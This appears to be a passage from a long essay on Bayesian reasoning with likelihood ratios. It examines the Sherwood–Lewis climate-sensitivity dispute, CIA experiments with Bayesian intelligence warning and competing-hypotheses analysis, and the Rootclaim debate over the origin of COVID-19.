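Before considering the evidence, the main calculation treats every value of the feedback as equally probable, while the alternative treats every value of the sensitivity as equally probable. These priors are very different, although both seem to express the same ignorance. With a forcing of 4.0, sensitivities between 2 and 3°C correspond to feedbacks between 1.33 and 2, and sensitivities between 5 and 6°C to feedbacks between 0.67 and 0.8. The first feedback interval is five times as wide as the second, so the main prior makes 2 to 3°C five times as probable as 5 to 6°C, whereas the alternative makes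 them equally probable.

Dropping a line of evidence also tests for dependence. If two lines share an error, removing one removes the double-counting, but also whatever that line contributed independently. Sherwood and colleagues therefore regard these tests as a generous limit on how much dependence between any two lines could matter.

They also looked for errors that might affect more than one line of evidence. The team ignored errors that would partly cancel out, because leaving them out makes the final range too wide rather than too narrow. Errors that would push two lines in the same direction were more worrying. The clearest example is an error in the predicted pattern of ocean warming, since the process evidence and the historical evidence both rely on climate models for that prediction. When the team allowed for a shared error of this kind, the 90% range from those two lines alone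 widened from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C. The change was small because each line's separate errors were much larger than the shared one.

Nobody can run this test for an error they haven't thought of. Sherwood and colleagues argue that a large unknown cloud feedback would probably have shown up in the historical record or past climates, unless a second unexpected effect hid it. They set aside the test that left out evidence from physical processes, which they considered too extreme, and concluded from the other tests that the 66% range could plausibly extend from 2.3 to 4.5°C.

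### Where the 0.9 degrees went

Both sides of the dispute started from a 2015 workshop at a German castle, which led to the assessment. The workshop's report, *Ringberg15* (Stevens, Abe-Ouchi and colleagues, 2015), lists Sherwood as an author and Lewis as a contributor.

In *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, Sherwood and Forest (2024) attributed Lewis's low estimate to "a selective use of evidence". They thought Lewis's most important changes were a smaller pattern effect and weaker aerosol cooling, which together allowed Lewis to use the historical record to rule out high values of climate sensitivity.

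The journal later published a response, *Comment on “Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?”* (Lewis, 2025). During review, Sherwood asked Lewis to show how much each change had contributed, and Lewis added the figures. Each row below also includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Change to the 2020 calculation | Median (°C) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | |
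| Prior and calculation of likelihoods | 3.23 | +0.13 |
| Carbon dioxide forcing, and conversion between two measures of sensitivity | 2.82 | −0.41 |
| Historical temperatures and forcings other than aerosols | 2.64 | −0.18 |
| Ice-age cooling and forcing | 2.51 | −0.13 |
| Mid-Pliocene warm period | 2.36 | −0.15 |
| Clouds and one other feedback | 2.19 | −0.17 |
| Aerosols and pattern effect | 2.16 | −0.03 |

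The two changes that Sherwood and Forest thought most important lowered the median by only 0.03°C. They come last in the table, and a different order would change the size of each step somewhat, but Lewis also tested them separately. Restoring the 2020 pattern effect alone raises the final median to 2.21°C, and restoring the 2020 aerosol estimate alone leaves it essentially unchanged.

This is surprising because the historical evidence looks very different in the two analyses. Taken alone, its central estimate fell from 5.8 to 2.2°C. But the original historical curve was nearly flat around the peak of the combined curve, so the likelihood ratio between neighbouring values there was close to 1. The revised curve peaked in the same place as the other curves, so it still had little effect on the median. Lewis's historical evidence also did not rule out high values, with a 90% range of 1.2 to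 7.6°C. In the public review of Lewis's comment (2025), Sherwood accepted that the original explanation might have been wrong.

Sherwood also wrongly said that the prior was the main reason for Lewis's narrower range. Lewis used a Jeffreys prior, which is calculated from how informative the data should be at each possible value. It is meant to produce 90% ranges that contain the true value about 90% of the time. With the likelihoods corrected, the 90% range was 2.25 to 4.85°C under Sherwood's prior and 2.3 to 5.05°C under Lewis's, so switching to Lewis's prior widened it. Lewis found that the 2020 method had understated the historical likelihood at high values. Correcting this error moved the estimate up, away from Lewis's answer. Sherwood conceded that the method was "probably not optimal" but said the effect on the final result was negligible.

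Sherwood and Forest still disagree with Lewis about what a probability should mean. They want it to express what someone "really expects and would bet big money on". Lewis considers such subjective methods unsound for science unless their ranges are calibrated. This disagreement matters for the upper limit but doesn't explain why Lewis's median is lower.

### The forcing and the feedback

The largest step in the table comes mainly from the forcing in the formula. The 2020 team defined sensitivity using simulations of a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Modellers plot the planet's energy imbalance against its warming over 150 years and draw a straight line through the points. The sensitivity is half the warming at which the line reaches zero imbalance, because quadrupling is two doublings. The slope of the line gives the feedback, and its value at zero warming gives an estimate of the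 forcing.

In almost all models, the feedback weakens as the simulation runs, so the points follow a curve and the straight line fitted to them starts below the true forcing. Lewis argues that anyone who divides by the line's slope must divide the line's starting value. Dividing the true forcing instead makes the sensitivity about 16% too high, based on 26 climate models. Lewis's correction and a slightly lower forcing reduce the process-evidence estimate from 4.0 ÷ 1.3 = 3.1°C to about 3.4 ÷ 1.3 = 2.6°C.

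Sherwood replied that the 2020 team had in effect taken both the forcing and the feedback from equilibrium responses, not from slopes, so Lewis's correction creates an inconsistency instead of removing one. Sherwood also noted that the team's process estimate matched the climate models' median of about 3.1°C. That match is weak support, because errors in the forcing and the feedback could cancel. Lewis's arithmetic is correct if the 2020 feedback estimates correspond to slopes over 150 years. The dispute therefore depends on how scientists measured each feedback, which a third party could check in the studies behind the assessment.

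Lewis's comment includes no result that restores Sherwood's forcing and keeps all the other revisions. It does include one without the three changes to clouds, aerosols and the pattern effect, which Lewis considers the most open to debate. That result has a median of 2.34°C and a 90% range of 1.65 to 3.6°C. A reader who agrees with Sherwood on all three would still be much closer to Lewis's answer than to Sherwood's, unless they also rejected the forcing correction or the revisions to the evidence from past climates.

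### Six revisions in one direction

Sherwood's broader complaint is that Lewis adopted the IPCC's newer values when they lowered the estimate but not when they would have raised it. Lewis replied that each new value should be judged by whether it is better, regardless of how it changes the estimate.

All six groups of revised inputs lowered the median. If each had been equally likely to raise or lower it, independently of the others, the chance of this would be 1 in 64. That is some evidence of selection, which need not have been deliberate. But the same pattern would also be likely if the 2020 inputs had generally been too high, so deciding between Sherwood and Lewis requires examining the inputs themselves.

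Lewis reduced the total cloud feedback from 0.45 to 0.27 watts per square metre per degree because newer research found a smaller contribution from low clouds. Sherwood objected that Lewis left the high-cloud estimate unchanged. The 2020 assessment treated high clouds as slightly reducing warming, but Sherwood cites 2024 papers by McKim, Sokol, Raghuraman and their colleagues as evidence against this. Lewis accepts that the cloud revision is quite uncertain. Restoring only the 2020 cloud feedback value raises Lewis's median sensitivity estimate to 2.28°C.

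For the ice age, Lewis used a smaller cooling than the 2020 assessment did. His figure matches a 2022 reconstruction by Annan and colleagues, although Tierney, Osman and their colleagues had found stronger cooling. Lewis argues that only Annan's method prevents the climate models' average cooling from biasing the result. A 2024 study by Cooper and colleagues may matter more. Both analyses adjusted their estimates upwards because they assumed that the planet was less sensitive in the ice age than it is now, but Cooper and colleagues found the opposite. Lewis says that replacing the adjustment would significantly lower the ice-age estimate in both analyses.

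The most important open question may be whether the current pattern of warming in the tropical Pacific will last. Climate models predict that the eastern part will eventually warm more than the western part, but the observed pattern has so far been different. Sherwood and colleagues assumed that this difference is temporary, in which case the historical record understates climate sensitivity. If it is a lasting response to carbon dioxide, the historical and process estimates are both too high. Sherwood and colleagues identified this possibility in 2020 as the main way their lines of evidence could share an error. Lewis cites several recent studies that question the models' prediction, while Sherwood cites others that still find a substantial pattern effect.

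### A narrower range with a dispute inside it

The shared framework has narrowed the range of serious disagreement. Sherwood and colleagues put 5% of the probability above 4.7°C and almost none below 1.55°C, while Lewis puts 5% below 1.55°C and almost none above 4.7°C. A reader who gives the two analyses equal weight should therefore be about 95% confident that the sensitivity lies between 1.55°C and 4.7°C. The IPCC's 2013 range was almost the same, but the IPCC gave it a probability of only 66% or more.

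Within that range, the framework has mostly shown where analysts disagree. Lewis puts the probability of a sensitivity below 2.3°C at over 50%, while Sherwood and colleagues put it at 5%, so their odds differ by a factor of at least 19. The IPCC largely followed Sherwood and colleagues in 2021, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4.0°C, and Sherwood and Forest still considered those distributions approximately valid in 2024. They argue that newer studies overstate their precision because each uses only one of several plausible sets of assumptions. In their view, analysts should average over the alternatives unless there is a good argument for ruling them out.

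Marvel and Webb both worked on the 2020 assessment, but their *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (2025) likewise describes the remaining range as large. The itemised comparison has at least changed which inputs scientists need to settle. In 2024, Sherwood and Forest were arguing about aerosols and the historical pattern effect. Lewis's table shows that agreeing on those two inputs would close almost none of the gap, and that the forcing calculation deserves attention first.

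## Intelligence warning: tests of whether the method improves judgement

Intelligence warning is a better field than climate science for testing whether likelihood ratios improve people's judgement. If an agency warns of an attack within 30 days, anyone can check the warning a month later, whereas nobody will know for decades whether Sherwood's or Lewis's estimate of climate sensitivity is closer to the truth.

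In the early 1960s the American psychologist Ward Edwards proposed a warning system in which experts judge a likelihood ratio for each incoming report, and a computer multiplies the ratios and displays the odds. Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, argued that an expert has to judge how likely Russia would be to launch 25 reconnaissance satellites in the three days before an attack, because calculation alone could not show it. Multiplying the ratios takes no expertise, and Edwards thought people did it badly in their heads.

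### Why a computer should do the multiplying

Some of the evidence came from experiments with bags of poker chips, some 60% blue and 40% red and others the reverse. An experimenter drew chips from one bag, replacing each before the next draw, and students estimated the probability that the bag was mostly blue. A blue chip has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, and each red chip cancels out one blue chip. If blue is ahead by 25 chips, starting odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5²⁵, or about 25,000 to 1. With leads that large, students gave probabilities of only 80 to 90%, or odds of between 4 to 1 and 9 to 1.

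Psychologists call it conservatism when people revise their odds less than Bayes' rule requires. Rewards for accuracy reduced it but did not remove it.

### An imaginary crisis in 1975

*Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) reports the main test of the proposal, which Edwards had described in more detail two years earlier. The experimenters taught students an invented history of the world up to 1975 and chose the top scorers in a two-hour exam. The 34 who finished worked through 18 scenarios, each with 60 reports from radar, intelligence sources and photographic satellites. After each report, they compared peace with each of five possible wars.

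The experimenters planned to ask for the probability of each report under each hypothesis, but found they couldn't estimate these probabilities themselves, because they depend on incidental details. For example, candied edelweiss on the cake at a diplomatic reception is less probable than candied flowers of any kind under every hypothesis. Such details don't affect the ratio between the probabilities, so the experimenters asked for ratios instead.

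One group gave likelihood ratios for the computer to multiply, and three other groups combined the evidence in their heads. The table shows the odds the other groups would reach when the first group reached 99 to 1 for war or for peace.

| What students gave after each report | Who combined the evidence | Odds of war | Odds of peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratios | Computer | 99 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
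| Revised odds | Student | 4 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| Revised probabilities | Student | 4.6 to 1 | 7.7 to 1 |
| A fair price for insurance against war | Student | 1.9 to 1 | 6.6 to 1 |

Edwards calculated these figures from lines fitted to the results. The charts stop at 10 to 1 in favour of war, so the figures for war come from extending the lines beyond the plotted data. The comparison for peace is more reliable, and it also shows a large gap.

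The groups mostly agreed on which wars the evidence favoured, but differed in how far they revised their estimates after a single report. Students in the first group gave a ratio above 2 or below 1/2 in about 2% of their judgements, compared with 0.2 to 0.3% in the other groups. The other groups were therefore already more cautious when judging individual reports, before there was a long list of ratios to multiply.

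A follow-up with 11 of the students suggests that seeing the current odds encourages this caution. Students who could see the odds while judging ratios moved them only about 65% as far, on a logarithmic scale, as those who could not. Edwards suspected that they were partly adjusting their ratios until the odds looked right, and recommended hiding the odds.

### Whether the caution was an error

Nobody knew the correct odds of war in the invented crisis. Edwards called the ratio system more efficient because the same evidence changed its odds more, but a computer that squared every ratio would score even higher by that standard, whether or not its odds were more accurate.

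Edwards had a reason for not rewarding whoever came closest to the truth. Suppose 70% of the chips in a bag are red, but the first six draws happen to be five blue and one red. Someone who puts the probability of a mostly red bag at 45% is closer to the truth than someone who says 5%, although the evidence supports 3%. The argument is good when everyone knows how the evidence arises, but it is weaker for the war scenarios, where the ratios came only from the students' own opinions.

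A smaller experiment by Lawrence Phillips gave students a task with a correct answer. When a computer multiplied the students' ratios, the resulting odds were roughly right, though sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough. They were far better than the odds the students worked out themselves. This supports the proposal more strongly than the war scenarios do, but other results were mixed. In a 1963 study by Kaplan, Lichtenstein and Newman, which used a complicated task about enemy bombing, results were slightly worse with the ratio method than without it.

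Conservatism may also be a sensible habit that looks like an error in the laboratory. Reports in ordinary life often repeat each other or turn out to be false. Ten reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, multiply to 1,024, but if they describe only three separate events, the right figure may be 8. Someone who settles on 10 would look very conservative if the reports were independent and slightly rash if they described only three events. The experimenters deliberately wrote largely unrelated reports, which suited multiplication. Edwards acknowledged this and expected the method to have a smaller advantage if the reports formed a developing story.

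### The Cuban missile crisis, replayed

The CIA began its own trials in 1967. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes one that used evidence from 1962 to estimate the odds that the Soviet Union would send strategic missiles to Cuba. The calculated odds were 1 to 10 in January, 1 to 3 by mid-September and even by the end of the first week of October. American aircraft photographed the missiles later that month.

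The September figure agreed with the official estimate at the time that the missiles were unlikely, but the calculation also showed the odds rising quickly. The people who chose the ratios in 1967 were supposed to reproduce how analysts had read the evidence in 1962, but they knew what had happened, so nobody can be sure they succeeded.

The team also had to decide what counted as one item of evidence. Before 1962, more than 200 reports from agents and refugees had alleged missiles in Cuba, and aerial photographs had confirmed none of them. Counting every report separately would give the most weight to whatever attracted the most reports, so the team combined reports of the same event. This left few items, and the final odds depended heavily on the starting odds, which were partly a guess.

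To allow for unreliable sources, the team raised each ratio to the power of the source's estimated reliability. In one report, a Cuban hinted that Cuba would soon be the "buckle" in a belt of bases. The team gave this a ratio of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.5, so it counted as 1.5^0.5, or about 1.2. The shortcut works for weak evidence but overstates strong evidence. At the same reliability, a ratio of 99 becomes about 10, but the correct ratio is about 3 if a fabricated report carries no information and the prior odds are even.

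Reliability is especially hard to judge when the report concerns the hypothesis itself. An analyst who thinks the Soviet Union would never send missiles to Cuba will also doubt a refugee who claims to have seen one there. Zlotnick advised treating the claim as the evidence and asking how much more likely such unconfirmed reports would be if missiles were on the way than if they were not. The same question helps in weighing statements that may be deceptive. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave public assurances that their military aid to Cuba was defensive. A government planning to send missiles secretly would probably say the same, so the assurance should have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

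*Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (Zlotnick, 1970) uses the assurances to illustrate another problem, that evidence loses value with age. Governments change their minds, so even an honest statement made in July is weaker evidence of policy by October. Analysts must reduce the weight of old evidence, either at a rate set in advance or by reassessing it.

Some evidence may also change what the adversary does. In 1962 President Kennedy warned publicly that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst might raise the odds that missiles were coming, because Kennedy was more likely to give the warning if they were, but Kennedy also hoped the warning would stop the shipment. Zlotnick suggested asking what the odds would be after the warning if they had been even before it. The answer gives a usable ratio, but the analyst has to judge the hypotheses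 directly, which the method was meant to avoid.

A composite hypothesis can also weaken evidence just when a crisis becomes most dangerous. If earlier threats have convinced an analyst that the only alternative to invasion is extreme pressure, troop movements towards the border are almost as likely under that alternative as under invasion. Their likelihood ratio is then close to 1, even though they seem to be strong evidence of invasion.

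### Six analysts and the Sino-Soviet border

In August 1969, several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes how the CIA used the crisis to compare the two ways of forming an estimate. On 30 August, six senior analysts from six offices gave their starting probabilities of an attack. Five gave figures between 20% and 40%, and Analyst B gave 85%. B's odds were therefore about 23 times those of the two analysts who said 20%.

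Each week in September, the analysts gave a new intuitive estimate and listed the events that had influenced it. The organisers merged overlapping events and put them all in one master list. Each analyst then judged how probable every event was if an attack was coming and if none was. The analysts sometimes disagreed about whether an event had happened, so they judged that too. Bayes' rule turned these answers into a second estimate, which became the starting point for the following week.

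The list could also include the absence of an expected event, such as Fisk's example of a week in which the Soviet army called up no reserves. As with the empty searches for Flight 447, the ratio depends on the detection rate. If an analyst would have a 60% chance of seeing a call-up before a war and no chance otherwise, seeing no call-up has a ratio of 0.4. If Soviet deception cuts the 60% chance to 20%, the ratio is 0.8.

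No attack came, so the lower estimates of the probability of war turned out to be more accurate. The Bayesian estimate was lower than the intuitive one every week for five of the six analysts, and higher every week for Analyst B. This is weak evidence that the method improves accuracy, because all six analysts were forecasting the same event. The calculation may only have moved each analyst further in the direction they already leaned. Fisk also words the hypothesis inconsistently, as a strike on China's nuclear facilities, a general offensive and a nuclear attack, and an analyst could reasonably give these very different probabilities.

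The records were more useful for explaining disagreements. Before the trial, analysts had accused each other of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check who had considered what. Afterwards, anyone could see that Analyst B had treated a visit to Peking by the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, as irrelevant, while Analyst E had considered it a strong sign that there would be no war. Fisk concluded that the method provided "a kind of accounting system" but did not claim that it always forecast better. Two of the analysts also valued the meetings for bringing the offices together, though meetings might do that without likelihood ratios.

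### Regular reports and quiet months

The CIA's Office of Political Research later used the method for regular reports on possible wars, including one between Israel and its neighbours. Most items of evidence changed the odds only slightly. In an example from Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an Israeli minister said the economy was in a state of war and scarcity. An analyst might judge that statement 99% likely if Israel was planning an attack and 80% likely if it was not, which would raise a 10% probability of attack to 12%.

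The office dealt with stale evidence by using only items from a fixed recent period and recalculating from the analysts' original estimates, which it updated from time to time. It also found that analysts occasionally chose ratings to produce the answer they wanted, especially when their names appeared beside their results, so it made the Bayesian charts anonymous and added a separate chart where named analysts could publish their hunches.

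By 1976, the reports had correctly given low probabilities to several wars that didn't happen. Schweitzer says the calculations moved towards "no hostilities" earlier than the analysts' intuition did. But a forecaster who always predicted peace would have been right just as often. The important test is whether the method gives early warning of a real attack without too many false alarms, and Schweitzer acknowledged that none of these cases had yet tested this.

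### Counting inconsistencies

Intelligence agencies more widely adopted another method, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), developed by Richards Heuer of the CIA. An analyst lists hypotheses across the top of a table and evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. Only ratings of inconsistency count towards the score, and the hypothesis with the least inconsistency ranks as the most probable. After the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq, a 2004 US law required agencies to use structured techniques, of which ACH is one of the best known.

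Ignoring the positive ratings can reverse the result. In the invented example below, ratings run from −2 to +2, and each step up doubles the probability of the evidence.

| Evidence | Rating for A | Rating for B | Likelihood ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | +2 | 0 | 4 |
| Item 2 | +2 | 0 | 4 |
| Item 3 | +2 | 0 | 4 |
| Item 4 | −2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Result | −2 | −1 | 32 |

ACH ranks B first because B has the smaller inconsistency score, but if the items are independent, the evidence favours A by a ratio of 32. "Consistent" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the evidence is probable given the hypothesis or that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence.

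Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, review tests of ACH, including one from 2018 that they ran with Mandeep Dhami. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to be trained in ACH and use it, or to work in their own way. The analysts judged which of four tribes a person belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, so the researchers could calculate the right answer by assuming the characteristics were independent within a tribe.

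The four probabilities should have added up to 100%. Their sum averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, compared with 33 for random guesses. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that ACH made analysts' judgements worse, but it provides no evidence that ACH improved them.

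ACH did help analysts to recognise which characteristics were informative. The ACH group's ratings of usefulness correlated at 0.68 with the correct values, against 0.17 in the other group. Yet the analysts in the ACH group who rated usefulness better were hardly any more accurate in their final probabilities. They could judge the evidence but did not combine it well, which is the problem Edwards wanted a computer to solve.

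In 2019, Dhami, Belton and Mandel examined the analysts' written work from the same trial. The ACH group was less likely to use the information about each tribe's share of the population. But 80% of the other group drew up ACH-style tables without instruction, and most of the ACH group departed from the rule of counting only inconsistencies. The trial is therefore a better test of training and instruction than of the scoring rule.

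Real analysts rarely receive exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates a task with vaguer evidence. Participants first assigned probabilities to phrases such as "likely" and to ratings of informants' reliability. They then judged whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The researchers compared each participant's conclusions with those that Bayes' rule implied from the participant's own numbers. Participants using ACH did no better than the others, and both groups were too conservative.

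Some participants may have been less conservative than this finding suggests. Almost a third had given at least one phrase a probability of 0 or 100%, which the researchers changed to 0.01% or 99.99% for the calculation. At 99.99%, an informant's claim has a likelihood ratio of 9,999. Some of these participants may have meant only that they were very confident, in which case the calculation gave the claim too much weight.

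In another experiment that they review, ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. Making the overlap more obvious increased the error.

### Networks built by groups

Software can allow for overlapping evidence if someone specifies how the items are connected. BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) helps groups specify these connections by building Bayesian networks, the kind of diagram Fenton and colleagues used for the Simonshaven killing. Each person first works alone, then sees the others' solutions and revises their own. This procedure, the Delphi technique, limits the influence of dominant group members. BARD also includes short courses and a tool that helps users explain their network in a written report.

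In the developers' early experiments, BARD helped people solve problems, reason and collaborate. In one, beginners who used the network software were better at finding Bayesian solutions to complex problems than people who had received only general training in probability. *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) compares the system with people working alone, as US intelligence analysts typically do. The comparison is useful to an agency deciding whether to adopt BARD, but it can't separate the benefit of the network from that of working in a group.

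### Better arithmetic and better warnings

Pooling people's answers can make them much more accurate, even without a network. In the 2018 ACH trial, the researchers rescaled each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, which reduced the average error from 23 to 15 percentage points. Averaging the rescaled answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. Some of the gain from rescaling required no insight from the analysts, since rescaling random guesses also cut their error, from 33 to 21 points. But the result supports Edwards's view that people should leave the combining to a machine, at least when the problem has a calculable answer.

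There is much less evidence that the method improves real warnings. To test this, an agency would have to record ratios before many crises, including several that ended in war, and compare the resulting odds with its analysts' ordinary estimates. The CIA trials provide better evidence that recording ratios helps locate disagreements, as with Kosygin's visit. Schweitzer also found that disputes between analysts were often about what particular items meant. Neither Schweitzer nor Fisk reports how often analysts resolved such disputes once they had found them.

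## The origin of COVID-19: a public debate scored with Bayes factors

Two opponents and two judges published their probabilities in a debate about the origin of COVID-19, unlike the CIA's analysts, who recorded theirs inside the agency. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, had developed Rootclaim, a method and website for analysing disputed questions with Bayes' rule, and offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. One was that the virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors found the first cases. Peter Miller, a programmer who had studied the subject in his spare time, took the bet and argued that people first caught the virus from animals at the city's Huanan seafood market.

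Alexander (2024) describes the debate in *Practically-A-Book Review*. The two sides agreed on two judges, who each received $5,000: Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the virus's genes and how to combine the evidence. In each, both sides argued for an hour and a half, then took questions for three hours. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, replaced Wilf for the session on genes. Both judges decided for Miller. Alexander, who held the stakes for a fee of $1,000, raised his probability of an animal origin from about 50% to 90%.

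Miller relied mainly on the early cases. The first five confirmed patients had links to the market, as did about half of the first 40, and the market sold live wild animals. Wilf relied on the outbreak's location in Wuhan and on the virus itself. The Wuhan Institute of Virology was a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses. In 2018 it joined American scientists in a rejected grant proposal to add furin cleavage sites to such viruses. A furin cleavage site is a short stretch of the spike protein that a human enzyme can cut, which helps the virus to infect the airways. Unlike its known close relatives, the COVID-19 virus has one.

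### Five sets of ratios

The participants called their numbers Bayes factors because "a leak" and "an animal origin" each cover several possibilities. In the table, ratios above 1 favour a leak and ratios below 1 favour an animal origin.

| | First known cases at the market | Everything else, including the prior | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilf (debate figures) | 1/1.5 | 16 million | 11 million to 1 for a leak |
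| Alexander | 1/500 | 30 | 17 to 1 for animals |
| Van Treuren | 1/1,000 | 3.5 | 280 to 1 for animals |
| Stansifer | 1/2,000 | 1.5 | 1,300 to 1 for animals |
| Miller | 1/4,000 | 1 in 7 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10²⁰ to 1 for animals |

Wilf's published analysis, which makes more allowance for error, gives only about 500 to 1 for a leak. Even with that figure, the results span 23 orders of magnitude. Most of the span comes from Miller's numbers, which he didn't mean seriously. Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* (2024) explains that Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 for a leak, before any allowance for human error. Miller answered with a slide that multiplied about 20 factors to reach odds of roughly 10²⁵ to 1 against a leak. He later convinced Alexander that the slide was pure trolling.

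Without Miller, the results still range from Wilf's 500 to 1 for a leak to Stansifer's 1,300 to 1 against, a factor of about 650,000, or 58 decibans. If Wilf's ratio for the market is still close to 1, the first known cases account for about 31 of those decibans. If both judges and Alexander had thought the market cases uninformative, they would have leaned towards a leak, though Stansifer only slightly.

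The starting odds and the furin cleavage site also matter a great deal. The starting odds compare the chance of a leak from the institute with the chance that a natural coronavirus pandemic would begin in Wuhan. They work out at 16 to 1 from Wilf's figures, 1 to 2.6 from Stansifer's, 1 to 12 from van Treuren's and 1 to 570,000 from Miller's. Counting all its unusual features, the furin cleavage site favoured a leak by a factor of about 360 for Wilf, 20 for Stansifer and 4 for van Treuren, but on Miller's figures it favoured an animal origin by a factor of 235.

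Alexander suggested that Wilf train five people in the method and see whether they independently reach similar answers. This would be like sending the same genetic variants to nine laboratories. Wilf doubted that the result would persuade a wide audience, but had no better idea.

### The first cases at the market

Miller reasoned that if the virus had escaped from a laboratory, the first known case could have been anyone in the city. About one resident in 10,000 was a vendor at the market, so he put the chance that the first known case would be a vendor at about 1 in 10,000.

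The likelihood ratio also depends on how probable this evidence is if the outbreak began with animals. Such an outbreak in Wuhan could have started somewhere other than the Huanan market, such as another market or a restaurant. Alexander gave the Huanan market a quarter of the opportunities, which lowers the ratio from 10,000 to 2,500. He then divided by 5 to allow for the possibility that Wilf was right, which gives the 500 in the table.

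The ratio depends heavily on how an analyst fills in the two halves.

| Basis for the estimate | Chance if the virus leaked | Chance if it came from animals in Wuhan | Ratio for an animal origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors as a share of residents | 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 2,500 |
| The market's rank among places people visit | 1 in 1,600 | 25% | 400 |
| Wilf's estimates after the debate | At least 1% | Under 3% | Under 3 |

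The second row uses check-ins on the social network Weibo, where the market ranked about 1,600th in the city. Wilf objected that people don't check in at seafood markets. He also argued that the market was an unusually good place for a first cluster to form because it had 10,000 visitors a day, poor ventilation and cold, wet surfaces. Miller replied that cases there had doubled about every three and a half days, the normal rate for the virus, so it had not spread unusually fast at the market.

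Wilf's better evidence comes from other cities. After 56 days without a detected local case, Beijing had an outbreak centred on its Xinfadi food market, and similar outbreaks followed at markets in Singapore and Thailand. Nobody thinks the virus jumped from animals in those places. Michael Weissman, a physicist who thinks a leak more likely, uses these outbreaks in his *Open Letter to Scott Alexander* to suggest a ratio of perhaps 20. Miller answers that contaminated goods, such as imported frozen fish, started them, which would mean that outbreaks begin at markets because of what the markets sell. Investigators could therefore resolve part of the dispute by counting how often the first cluster appeared at a market when an infected person, rather than a product, had brought the virus to the city.

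All three rows also depend on the assumption that the first known cases show where the virus was spreading. If hospitals had tested only patients with links to the market, they would have found a market cluster wherever the outbreak began, and the ratio would be about 1. Alexander argues that the search wasn't that narrow. The authorities recognised the connection on 30 December 2019 and added it to their diagnostic criteria on 3 January, but 10 of the 19 earliest patients in one group of hospitals already had links to the market.

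*An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable* (Weissman, 2026) cites the official record of the search for cases. On 30 December, investigators screened the city for pneumonia patients who had been exposed to the market. The next day they looked in nearby hospitals and in the surrounding neighbourhood. This search can't explain the first few patients, whom doctors had already found, but it could have affected the larger set of cases that scientists later mapped.

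That map, from a 2022 paper by Worobey and colleagues, seemed to be strong evidence for the market because even patients with no known link to it tended to live nearby. They lived only about 70% as far from it as the patients with a link did, which Weissman thinks is a sign of a biased search. If investigators found people either through a link to the market or because they lived near it, the unlinked patients in the data would mostly be people who lived nearby. Suppose the search found half of the unlinked patients near the market but only 5% of those further away. The nearby patients would then be overrepresented by a factor of 10 relative to the others, wherever the outbreak had started.

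Alexander offers another explanation: vendors infected people at local restaurants, while customers came from all over the city. Worobey and a colleague, Débarre, also showed that chance clustering could be larger than the original paper had assumed. Weissman replies that their model produces such a large difference only if the virus moved in very short steps around the market, and that a neighbourhood with such unusual spread could have had a cluster even if the virus came from elsewhere. Nobody has measured how strongly the search favoured the neighbourhood, so the ratio assigned to the map should be much smaller than first seemed right.

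### What the laboratory would have had to do

The lab-leak hypothesis covers both a virus that scientists built and one that they collected in the wild. Most of the debate was about the first possibility, which requires the institute to have had a close relative of the virus to build from. Wilf and Stansifer put the chance of this at 50%, van Treuren at 1% and Miller at 0.1%, so this judgement alone can change the odds by a factor of 500. Miller pointed out that the institute regularly published lists of its viruses, and that none of them was close enough. Deigin replied that laboratories often have a backlog of unpublished samples.

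The second version needs no engineering, but the furin cleavage site is much weaker evidence for it. If nature produced the site whether or not the virus leaked from a lab, the site's likelihood ratio is about 1. Suppose an analyst assigns 40% of the probability of a leak to an engineered virus, for which the site's ratio is 20, and 60% to a collected virus, for which it is 1. The ratio for a leak of either kind is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 1 = 8.6. Multiplying the prior odds of any leak by 20 would overstate the evidence.

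The details of the site raise a similar problem. Miller argued that an engineer would have had only a 1 in 10 chance of choosing one of its odd features and a 1 in 20 chance of choosing another, or 1 in 200 for both. Alexander notes that scientists who make one strange choice may be more likely to make another, perhaps because they want to study natural-looking sites. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the engineers were studying such sites, and that they would then have had a 1 in 2 chance of choosing each feature. The chance of both features is then 0.1 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 1/200, or about 3%, about six times Miller's figure.

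A likelihood ratio also has to use the same evidence on both sides. A 2022 paper by Pekar and colleagues originally gave odds of 60 to 1 that the virus had jumped from animals to people twice rather than once. According to Weissman, correcting errors in the code reduced the odds to 4.3 to 1, but a mistake in the logic remained, because the paper required a much more specific pattern from one jump than from two. Weissman compares this to investigating a burglary by dividing the chance that one suspect drives a car by the chance that the other drives a blue Toyota.

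### A ceiling on large ratios

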